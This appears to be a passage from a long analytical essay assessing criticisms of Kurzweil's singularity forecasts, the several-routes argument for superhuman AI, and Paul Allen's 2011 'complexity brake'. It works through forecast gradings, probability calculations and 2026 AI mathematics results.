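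In his reply, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that smooth growth can still reach a level at which it changes the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same eightfold growth took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the effects were enormous.

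Kurzweil is right about this, but it makes his date depend on the level he chooses, and AI Impacts found no good reason for the level behind 2045. Kelly's objection therefore counts against the date in K. It doesn't affect Good's argument, which depends on machines becoming better than people at designing machines, whatever year that happens. Kelly also doubts that people are clever enough to build a mind that can build a still cleverer one. That is an objection to X, and it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's charts.

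### Extrapolating from computers to everything else

A forecast can fail even if the trend it is based on continues. Lanier cites a 1966 prediction in *Time* magazine that by 2000 automation would be so advanced that no American would need to work for a living. He says technology and productivity kept growing exponentially, but people went on working. He suggests several possible reasons, including rising inequality and a work ethic built into law and habit.

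Kurzweil answered that one bad forecast in a magazine doesn't discredit every trend. That is fair, but Lanier's example is still some evidence against R. If laws and habits kept decades of automation from ending work, they could also slow the effects of AI, however engineers build it. The example tells us little about whether AI will surpass people.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann goes further and denies that progress has sped up at all. He compares his own life with his grandmother's, which ran from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while he has mainly seen the growth of computing. His choice of inventions invites the same complaint as Kurzweil's choice of milestones, and one reader responded with a very long list of things he had left out.

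If Nordmann is right, though, it matters for an intelligence explosion in general as well as for Kurzweil's timeline. Kurzweil's law and Good's loop both assume that better tools speed up research, and decades of exponentially cheaper computing should have tested that assumption well. But it would be a weak test of an intelligence explosion, because those computers only assisted human researchers, and Good was writing about machines that do the research themselves.

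Nordmann's other example counts only against the predicted merger of people with machines. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected these interfaces to reach the speed of speech by 2020. They ignored how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit, which faster electronics would not change.

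Lanier also argues that computers can get faster without computer science getting better. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year, but he counted on brain research to supply the missing software. Every route to superhuman AI needs software, so Lanier's doubt also applies to S. Paul Allen later developed it into an argument against any route succeeding by 2045.

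### Grading the predictions

Kurzweil often points to his record. In his 2010 review, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning only a few years off, for a total of 86 percent. He rated 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, arranged an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer graded statements in a random order, and one graded all 172. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. Of all the grades, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group of volunteers, recruited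 through the site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false.

In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for the same book's predictions about 2019, after a call for volunteers titled *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. This time 34 people gave more than 3,000 grades to 105 statements. About half the grades were plain "false", and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. All the graders rejected his prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through lenses in front of the eyes.

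Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and found only 7 percent correct. The figures range from 7 to 86 percent, partly because the graders used different lists and partly because they had to decide what counted as a single prediction. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appears as two statements on Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A grader who treated them as one prediction would have recorded only a failure.

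Many of the predictions are also very loose. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, complains in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that most have so many loopholes they "border on the unfalsifiable". Kurzweil predicted displays that project images directly onto the eyes, and counted this as correct because such displays existed, though hardly anyone used them. He also defended a prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboards by counting cameras and music players as computers. One prediction for 2019 was so obscure that a volunteer asked what Kurzweil was talking about.

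Kurzweil is not the only forecaster to grade his own work generously. Another futurist, in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, reports a similar review of forecasts from the 1990s, with 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct.

Even a fair score would be hard to interpret. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 results pointed out that a forecaster can raise their score with obvious predictions, or make many predictions about computer speed that will all succeed or fail together. Armstrong thinks that even 30 percent is much better than chance, because the predictions were so specific. Luu also graded other well-known futurists and found that 3 percent of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions and 10 percent of Patrick Dixon's were correct, so Kurzweil's 7 percent is in line with theirs.

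The record is still evidence against K, because the same person made those predictions with the same method, over an even longer period. It is weaker evidence against S. Some readers of the 2019 results suspected that Kurzweil is broadly right but expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. In that case, the human-level AI he forecast in 1999 for 2029 would arrive in 2059, so K would be false but S would still be likely.

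Kurzweil's failed predictions bear more directly on whether AI would change society quickly. He often defends a prediction by showing that somebody had built the device, while his critics answer that few people used it. A long delay between invention and common use would also slow AI's effects on society.

### Motive and reputation

Kelly compares Kurzweil's singularity to the Rapture, when believers expect to rise to heaven without dying. Similarly, anyone who survives until the singularity in the 2040s will supposedly live forever. Nordmann accuses singularity believers in general of wishful thinking.

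Kurzweil's forecasts about aging give this charge some support. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so people would gain years faster than they aged. Luu points out that it actually rose by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, fifteen years after the original forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date by eighteen years, to 2029. He replied to Lanier that he sees the future as "neither utopian nor dystopian", and that technology will bring new dangers as well as cures. But he also called the overall direction good, even spiritual.

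A motive such as hope of eternal life can explain why someone would believe a claim whether or not it was true, which makes their belief poor evidence for the claim but doesn't make the claim false. Motives also vary from one believer to another. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* quotes Good's description of the last invention people need ever make, which includes the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Hope of eternal life is a poor explanation for his worry about control.

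Muehlhauser says that Kurzweil's writings and public persona were among the main reasons he didn't take ideas about the singularity seriously for a long time. He changed his mind after reading a more sensible version on the blog Overcoming Bias. A commenter on his review dismissed the singularity after reading a Wikipedia article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, but still believed that AI was achievable and would have a profound effect on the world.

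Whether distrust of Kurzweil should change a person's mind depends on how much they had relied on him. Someone who raised their estimate of S because a famous inventor was so sure of it, then decided from the gradings of his predictions that his confidence is not evidence, should return to their earlier estimate. They should also give less weight to people who were only repeating him. But they have no reason to go lower, since that would require his predictions to be wrong so reliably that the opposite was a good bet.

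Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion because they have thought through Good's argument doesn't need to adjust that belief for Kurzweil's record as a forecaster. They can examine each step themselves, and the steps are equally good or bad whoever presents them. With Kurzweil's charts, most readers have to trust that he copied the numbers fairly. Luu's figures for life expectancy are a good reason to check his other charts.

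### If computing stops getting cheaper

An objection to Kurzweil's curves would be evidence against S as well as K if it showed that growth in computing power was about to stop. Every route to superhuman AI that needs cheap computation would then slow down, including routes that Kurzweil never considered.

The reader in the previous section gave S a 60 percent chance and K 5 percent. Suppose this reader thinks S has a 70 percent chance if computing keeps getting cheaper and a 30 percent chance if that trend stalls soon, and puts the chance of a stall at 25 percent. That gives 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30, or 60 percent. If new evidence raises the chance of a stall to 75 percent, the chance of S falls to 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30, or 40 percent. Learning only that Kurzweil's scenario was false would have lowered the chance of S from 60 to 58 percent.

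The effect on X would depend on whether AI could keep improving itself through better software on existing computers. R might suffer least, since firms could spend years finding uses for the AI they already had.

To count against an intelligence explosion in general, a critique of Kurzweil's curves needs evidence that growth in computing power will stall before computers are powerful enough for one. Pointing out that an exponential might turn into an S-curve isn't sufficient, because the early data fit a high ceiling just as well as a low one. Evidence from chip factories that engineers had run out of ways to make computation cheaper would be much stronger, and it would matter just as much if Kurzweil had never made a forecast.

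## Several routes to superhuman AI and the requirements they share

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 case for an intelligence explosion relies on there being several routes to superhuman AI, not on growth in computing or any other trend continuing. Both worked at the organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* doesn't rely on most of the claims that Kurzweil's critics attack. It doesn't assume that Moore's law will continue, that technology follows exponential curves rather than S-shaped ones, that progress in AI will speed up rather than slow down, or that better hardware brings better software. It also avoids telling a detailed story about the future, because a story made of many probable steps can still be improbable.

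Muehlhauser and Salamon treat an intelligence explosion as a convergent outcome, one that can come about in several ways. One of their examples is the eye. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved eyes with lenses separately, so a reason to think one lineage would never evolve good eyes would not have been a reason to think no animal would. Citing Tversky and Kahneman, they add that people tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are.

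They conclude that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that much better AI would probably follow fairly quickly. Software can run on more and faster hardware, copy itself and edit its own code, none of which a brain can do. An AI with almost any goal would also have a reason to improve itself, since becoming more capable would make it more likely to reach that goal.

The comparison with eyes also suggests a weakness in the argument. Every eye needs light, and many fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes. If all the routes to superhuman AI need the same thing, having many routes supports the argument much less.

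### Where the routes stand in 2026

Muehlhauser and Salamon name two broad ways to build human-level AI, designing it from scratch and emulating a human brain. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five routes in his 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Designers could borrow a few principles from the brain, work from pure mathematics, or use enormous computing power to search for a solution, for instance by simulating evolution. They could also emulate a brain. The fifth route is indirect, with genetic engineering and better institutions making people smarter before they build the AI.

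The most advanced AI in 2026 is designed from scratch, using neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. These systems do programming and mathematics that no program could do in 2012. They mix two of Bostrom's routes, since neural networks and learning from rewards are ideas from the brain, while training relies on massive computing power. The purely mathematical route, which he preferred because the designers would understand what they were building, has produced nothing comparable. Simulating evolution seems to require a great deal of computing power. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's book, mentions a quick calculation that it will be infeasible for a century unless someone makes the process more efficient.

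Brain emulation has progressed, but from a low base. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. Emulating a brain requires recording what its neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building a computer model that works the same way inside. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Recording is harder. Nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, capture about half.

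In September 2026, people shared videos of a simulated fruit fly brain playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. The demo worked on only one track, according to its creator, and made little use of what the fly would see. The map of the fly's nervous system gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, so programmers have to guess or fit the strengths.

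The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a more ambitious project, which will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. The project is unlikely to produce an emulation on its own. Zanichelli and colleagues say little about scans taken from outside the skull, because these can't pick out individual neurons.

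In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons gives rough dates for brain emulation if researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain, most likely a zebrafish's. He suggests a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, costing about a billion dollars, and a human one in the late 2040s, costing tens of billions. He says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years, potentially to almost 2100.

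Objections to brain emulation often mention Kurzweil. In *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), a blogger made fun of "Kurzweilians" who were excited about a new map of 1,500 cubic micrometers of mouse brain, a tiny fraction of the whole that had taken an enormous amount of work. Researchers have since reconstructed a cubic millimeter, more than 600,000 times as much, though that is still about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain. The objection was reasonable in 2015, but it applied only to emulation, because training neural networks doesn't require a brain map.

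Making people cleverer is probably the slowest route. If parents began choosing embryos for intelligence today, the children would need at least twenty years to become researchers. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines depends on brain implants. Schons says these usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, and the brain has about 86 billion. Bostrom doesn't expect enhanced people to keep up with machines. He likes this route because he would rather have more competent people in charge when superhuman AI arrives, even if they build it sooner.

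### Independent routes and linked routes

If three independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of producing superhuman AI by 2100, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 48.8 percent, more than twice the chance of any single route.

Now suppose that all three routes need the same condition, which has a 40 percent chance of holding. If it holds, each route succeeds half the time, independently of the others. If it doesn't, they all fail. Each route still has a 20 percent chance of success, half of 40. But even when the condition holds, all three fail one time in eight, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.4 × 7/8, or 35 percent. Someone who estimated the routes one at a time would get the same three numbers in both cases and wouldn't see that the shared condition lowers the chance of at least one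 success.

A critique can rule out one route for reasons that apply only to that route, or it can make the shared condition less likely:

| | Independent routes | Routes with a shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Each route succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| At least one succeeds | 48.8% | 35% |
| At least one succeeds, after a critique rules out one route | 36% | 30% |
| At least one succeeds, after a critique halves the chance of the shared condition | – | 17.5% |

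When the routes share a requirement, completely ruling out one route lowers the probability of superhuman AI by 5 percentage points. Halving the chance that the requirement is met lowers it by 17.5 points, even though every route remains possible. A critique of Kurzweil therefore counts against superhuman AI in general to the extent that it makes a shared requirement less likely.

The reason for a failure matters too. If the third route fails and nobody knows why, it may be because the shared condition does not hold. The chance that the condition holds then falls from 40 to 25 percent, and the chance that at least one of the other two routes succeeds falls from 30 to about 19 percent. If researchers can show that the route failed for a reason of its own, such as a problem with preserving brain tissue, the chance of success by another route stays at 30 percent.

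Progress on one route can also speed up another. According to The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that work on emulation would contribute to brain-inspired AI before anyone completed an emulation. AI could also speed up emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo whose writer relied heavily on the AI model Claude for calculations and drafting, puts human emulation decades away if nobody builds human-level AI first. With such AI, it might take only a year or a few years, because AI could trace the neurons and design the experiments.

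If the memo is right, emulation adds little to the chance of superhuman AI, even if somebody will probably achieve it one day. Suppose trained neural networks have a 50 percent chance of becoming superhuman, and emulation has an 80 percent chance if they do and a 10 percent chance if they don't. Emulation then has a 45 percent chance overall, but it raises the chance that at least one route succeeds only from 50 to 55 percent. A perfect refutation of emulation would therefore lower that chance by only 5 percentage points.

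### What every route needs

Muehlhauser and Salamon list several things that could delay AI: an end to Moore's law, discoveries that get harder to make, a collapse of society, and people deciding not to build it. Each would affect most or all of the routes.

Kurzweil's critics, including Modis and Luu, have raised more doubts about computing power than about any other requirement the routes share. Muehlhauser and Salamon don't assume that it will keep growing at the old pace, but every route still needs a certain amount of it. Brain emulation may be close to having enough. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with simple model neurons would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second and 20,000 AI processors, roughly a large data center. Modis's proposed ceiling of 10²⁵ is a million times higher. Schons thinks the main problem is getting enough biological data, which faster chips wouldn't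 solve. Nobody knows how much more computing power trained neural networks would need to become superhuman, so a stall in computing growth might stop that route or only delay it.

Critics have paid less attention to funding. According to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, while spending on emulation is modest. A financial crash that ended the AI boom would hurt the leading route most and would probably make money scarce for the others too. Quiggin comes closest to the subject when he discusses how demand responds to cheaper computers, but his remarks are more about economic growth than about who would pay for research.

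Political permission could matter more. Muehlhauser and Salamon report that the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter both think the most likely obstacle to AI is unwillingness to build it, including active efforts to prevent it. Modis comes close to this objection when he cites car accidents as evidence that societies bring runaway trends under control. How many routes a law would block depends on its wording. A limit on training large neural networks would leave brain emulation legal, but a ban on all superhuman AI would cover both.

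A disaster that ended modern science would block every route to superhuman AI. In The Conversation, Bostrom says such a catastrophe is the only reason machines might never reach superhuman intelligence. That seems too strong, because he also assumes that scientific and technological progress continues, which depends on money and politics as well as survival. The objections to Kurzweil's curves and forecasting record don't make a disaster more likely.

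Finally, intelligence well above the human level has to be possible, and people have to be able to build it. Muehlhauser and Salamon think humans are probably not near the upper limit, because we may be only the first species clever enough to build a civilization, and computers already far outperform us at arithmetic and chess. Kelly's doubt is about whether people could build such a mind, not whether one is possible.

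Lanier's complaint that software lags behind hardware also applies to brain emulation. Emulation may need less theory than other routes, since engineers would copy a brain instead of inventing one, but it still needs some. Bostrom wrote that it would need no deep theoretical breakthrough. However, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that nobody can yet work out what neurons do from a map of their connections, or say which biological details an emulation needs.

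An intelligence explosion also needs Good's feedback loop to keep going. Suppose the 35 percent in the example is the chance of getting AI good enough to start the loop, and the loop then has an even chance of taking off. The chance of an explosion would be 17.5 percent. Adding more routes could not raise it above 20 percent, because the shared condition has only a 40 percent chance of holding and the loop would still have only an even chance of taking off.

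### Long lists and long chains

In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the forum writer TFD warns that a long list of possibilities can make almost anything look likely if the writer slightly overrates each one. If ten independent routes each have a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If someone gives each route 5 percent instead, the combined chance rises to about 40 percent, although no single estimate looks unreasonable. TFD adds that people rarely do this calculation. They just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several possibilities would be enough, which leaves the overestimate hidden.

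An enthusiast can also lengthen the list by splitting one route into several. Three companies training similar neural networks are hardly three independent routes, and Bostrom's list already contains two routes that have largely merged. A safer method is to estimate each new route's chance of success if all the earlier ones have failed. In the example with the shared condition, the first route has a 20 percent chance, the second has 12.5 percent if the first has failed, and the third has about 7 percent if both have failed. The chances fall because each failure makes it more likely that the condition is missing. Together they give the same 35 percent as before, and a tenth route would add almost nothing.

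Skeptics can make the opposite mistake by listing many steps that superhuman AI supposedly requires, giving each a modest probability and multiplying them. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages to winning the Republican presidential nomination, gave Donald Trump an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Even chances at the last two would have left him at 25 percent, but prediction markets put his chances at about 75 percent, and he won the nomination.

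*Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a reference entry on the idea, notes that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in advance, since he surprised many people. The mistake was to keep the later stages at 50 percent even assuming he had passed the earlier ones, because a candidate who gets that far is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Yudkowsky describes two other common errors. People treat a stage as necessary when there is another way to reach the outcome, and they avoid probabilities like 95 percent for fear of overconfidence, so multiplying enough stages drives any estimate toward zero.

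Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out other paths because he thought one was much more likely than the others. One reader answered that it is hard to properly estimate each step on that assumption. By Kaufman's numbers, a person had only about a 3 percent chance of being frozen and staying frozen without a problem. If that did happen, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step.

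Other readers objected to calling the method a fallacy. One recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research program, used it all the time. They have a point, since multiplying is correct when every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Particular dates and a merger with machines are necessary steps in Kurzweil's scenario because they are part of its definition. Superhuman AI in general doesn't require them, so a skeptic can't include their probabilities when estimating how likely it is.

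The probabilities of the shared requirements do have to be multiplied together. If a skeptic gives computing power, money, political permission, the absence of disaster, and room above human intelligence 70 percent each, the product is about 17 percent. But these requirements are not independent. If computing keeps improving, investors are probably still paying for it, governments still allow it, and no disaster has struck. If the first requirement has a 70 percent chance and each of the others has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the product is about 46 percent. On those numbers, superhuman AI could have at most a 46 percent chance, however many routes there are, because at least one route would still have to work.

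## Paul Allen's 2011 argument against every route by 2045

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that no route to superhuman AI would succeed by 2045. Their *Technology Review* essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, takes its title and its date from Kurzweil. But most of the argument is about what anyone would need to know to write the software, so it would apply equally to a programmer who wasn't following Kurzweil's ideas.

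### Three ways to get the software

Allen and Greaves object that much of the exponential growth described by the law of accelerating returns comes from better hardware. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post with long excerpts from both sides, includes their point that faster computers would only run today's programs faster, while a singularity would need smarter programs.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* presents the rest of Allen's essay as an argument by cases. Researchers could get the software for human-level AI by learning in detail how the brain works, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. If none of these succeeds by 2045, there will be no human-level AI by then, and so no superhuman AI.

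Allen and Greaves argue that understanding the brain will take too long because of a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog, quotes their view that the brain is getting harder to understand because each closer look shows more variation among neurons. They also say that progress in fields like neuroscience is irregular, and compare it with nuclear fusion and cancer research, where breakthroughs rarely come on schedule.

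Allen and Greaves think that copying a brain also requires understanding how it works. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. They say researchers have tried hundreds of times to link simulated neurons into a working model, and each time needed to know what the neurons were for, how their connections changed and how groups of them processed information.

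The remaining route is building an AI from scratch, which looked a long way off in 2011. IBM's Watson had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the science writer Matt Ridley reports that Allen considered its knowledge brittle and limited to its domain. More generally, Allen and Greaves write that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity", in a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, a site that maps arguments.

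All three cases therefore require a science of cognition, and Allen and Greaves think the complexity brake will keep anyone from developing one in time. If they are right on both points, adding more routes does not make a singularity by 2045 more likely.

### What the argument rules out

If Allen and Greaves's argument is sound, every forecast of superhuman AI by 2045 is false, including those of Kurzweil and many of his rivals. The argument goes further than most objections to Kurzweil's charts, which only take away a reason to believe him.

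The argument doesn't show that superhuman AI will never arrive. Allen and Greaves say this kind of singularity "might one day occur", and their "complexity brake" slows progress without stopping it. They add that people will probably still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity is near, which would make S false for 2100 as well. But that is a guess about how long the brake will keep progress slow, and their case against 2045 doesn't establish it.

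Suppose a reader gives superhuman AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2045 and a 30 percent chance of arriving between then and 2100. If Allen and Greaves convince this reader only that it won't arrive by the end of 2045, the chance that it arrives by 2100 falls from 60 percent to 30 out of 70, or about 43 percent. It should fall further if the reader also accepts the complexity brake, which would still be slowing research in 2046.

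Allen's complexity brake bears less directly on an intelligence explosion. It could delay the explosion by delaying the first AI able to improve AI, but the idea of an intelligence explosion doesn't specify a date. The brake would count against that idea only if each discovery also made the next one harder for machines doing research.

The argument's strength in 2011 depended on its estimates of how fast progress would be. AI Impacts found too little evidence in the essay to judge those estimates, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, that doesn't settle whether 34 years is long enough.

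If scientific breakthroughs are too irregular to predict, one may also come decades earlier than a skeptic expects. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, written the week the essay appeared, included this exception in its summary, saying that the brake would slow progress unless there were rare and unexpected insights.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine about a week later with *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title Allen had borrowed. Allen and Greaves cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay on accelerating returns. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer objections like theirs, including the complaint that software lags behind hardware.

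Allen and Greaves had also written that Kurzweil's law is not a law of physics, and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole is very predictable, and he thinks the same is true of individual inventors and technology as a whole. The comparison shows that a reliable trend can come from unpredictable parts, but not that technology has such a trend. Physicists can derive the behavior of a gas from the motion of its molecules, while Kurzweil relies mainly on the past trend. The measures he mentions are also of price-performance and capacity, whereas Allen and Greaves were asking about software.

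Kurzweil's best-known answer to Allen is about the size of the genome. Allen had said that evolution precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular function. Kurzweil replied that if every circuit had its own design, describing them all would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. According to Ridley, who found the reply persuasive, Kurzweil puts the genome's information at 25 million bytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, or four million for each of those bytes, so most of its wiring must come from repeated patterns and learning.

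This is a good objection to the claim that every circuit has its own separate design. It is weaker evidence that the brain will be easy to understand, because a short set of instructions can produce something very complicated. Modern AI is an example. Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.1*, a course page on the limits of AI, explains that researchers have a good understanding of how these systems are trained, but find it very difficult to trace how a trained one reaches a particular answer. A mind may therefore grow from a short recipe, as Kurzweil argues, and still be extremely hard to explain, as Allen and Greaves argue.

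Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use that knowledge to design better AI. He thereby conceded much to Allen and Greaves, because his own plan depended on progress in brain science. But he added, almost in passing, that much of AI had already advanced without significant insight into how the brain does the same things.

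### Whether a copy needs a theory

Other critics disputed the claim about copying. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a great deal about brain emulation, replied in *Allen & Greaves On Ems* that a detailed enough simulation of a bird's body would fly, whether or not the programmer understood flight. People need to understand a system only to know which details they can leave out, so they don't need that understanding if they can keep them all. Hanson expected a century of cheaper computing to make this brute-force approach possible.

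In an interview with John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he says an emulation still requires knowing how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the cells together produce thought. Allen and Greaves say modelers also need to know what larger groups of neurons do.

Hanson had been in a similar dispute that January. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, objected that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both, and that there is no reason to expect the same of something that evolved. Hanson replied that the brain's function is to process signals, which works only if the signals are largely separate from the cells' other activity, so a copy could ignore the rest. A biologist who commented on his reply to Allen doubted that long-term memory is so separate, since alcohol and concussion affect it.

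Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, also argued that people only need to scan and model a brain. He assumed scanners would keep improving exponentially, so his reply depends on a trend much like Kurzweil's. He expected the scanners to capture the brain's activity as well as its structure, and pointed to functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows activity across the living brain. But this method scans from outside the skull, so it can't pick out individual neurons.

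Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves look roughly right about how long copying a brain will take, since even Schons's rough date for a human emulation falls after 2045. But they may be wrong about why it will take that long. Much of what modelers lack is basic measurements, such as the strength of each connection in a fly's brain, and better instruments could provide those without a theory of cognition.

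### Readers who never believed the schedule

When someone posted the essay on LessWrong as *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, the first reader to complain objected to the words "on schedule", joking that more people on the forum believed in the God of the Bible than in Kurzweil's schedule. Another gave little weight to Kurzweil's dates but doubted that some of Allen's objections were relevant, because Allen treated copying human intelligence as necessary for a singularity. A third said the arguments for superhuman AI mattered far more than any projected curve.

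For these readers, the attack on Kurzweil's schedule changed almost nothing. But they couldn't dismiss the whole essay as an attack on that schedule, because Allen also denied that anyone would build superhuman AI by 2045. Someone who expected it in 2040 for reasons unrelated to Kurzweil still needed to answer Allen's claim about cognition.

One reader in the thread said Hanson was so predictably in favor of the singularity that his reply was no evidence at all. Another sensibly answered that people should judge his objections by whether they are correct. If they are, anyone who had become more doubtful because of Allen's essay should undo most of that change.

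Some of the optimism in the thread looks less justified now. A reader who did research on brain mapping said that engineers were already discussing how to film a working brain at the resolution of their wiring maps, and saw no prohibitive engineering difficulty over the next 25 years. Fifteen years later, researchers still can't do this even for a worm.

### AI without a science of cognition

The essay's weakest part turned out to be its treatment of AI built from scratch. A table in Communications of the ACM contrasts older AI, in which people wrote the rules, with current systems that train themselves on masses of data and are only loosely connected to the study of cognition. Engineers can build a neural network without knowing in advance how a person would produce the answers it gives. They choose its structure and a training method, and the training adjusts the strength of its connections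 until its answers improve.

Allen said that AI couldn't, for example, infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A LessWrong reader replied that by the time a machine could do that, human-level AI would probably not be far away. Language models now make such inferences easily, write software and prove theorems, so the complaint about Watson's narrow knowledge doesn't apply to them.

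*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, the blog post that excerpted the debate, sided with Allen and went further. It warned that trying to reach human-level intelligence by vastly expanding a model of networks of neurons was a dead end that would waste billions of dollars. Today's neural networks are not faithful models of neurons, but they have become far more capable because companies have made them enormously larger.

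Mathematics is a demanding test because proofs require original reasoning and other people can check them. In August 2026, Anthropic described asking its AI model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It says that all the important zeros of a certain function, the points where the function equals zero, lie on a single line. Claude didn't prove it, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had produced results in fields including geometry, group theory and cryptography.

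On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that Alpöge discovered the proof while working with Claude and that it filled more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

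These results are strong evidence against the premise that such software needs a deep science of cognition first. If the premise were true, systems built without that science should have stalled well before doing research that mathematicians had failed to do for more than a century. The results don't completely refute the premise, because Allen and Greaves were writing about software that could start a singularity, and AI in 2026 still falls short of people in some ways. Alpöge also worked with Claude on the proof, so it doesn't show that Claude could have produced it without him.

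The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against placing people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, since an AI can be excellent at one task and poor at another. So skill at proving theorems doesn't show that AI can match people at everything else.

AI's remaining weaknesses may be the ones that require a science of cognition, as a defender of Allen and Greaves could argue. But that claim is much narrower than the one they made in 2011, and it needs its own evidence. Improving an AI that is poor at some task may require a theory of how people do it, or it may only require better training.

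### A weak case and an unproved date

Allen and Greaves argued by cases, so their conclusion depends on their account of each one. Their account of copying a brain was reasonable, because they could learn from actual attempts. But the "from scratch" case covered every method that anyone might invent in the next 34 years. To rule out all of them, Allen and Greaves needed a reason that would also apply to methods nobody had thought of yet. They argued that any such method would need a science of cognition, but that now looks wrong.

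The mathematician James Maynard was more careful about Claude's partial result in August. TechSpot quotes him as saying there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. He had ruled out only those approaches, so the proof Alpöge released about three months later doesn't make him wrong.

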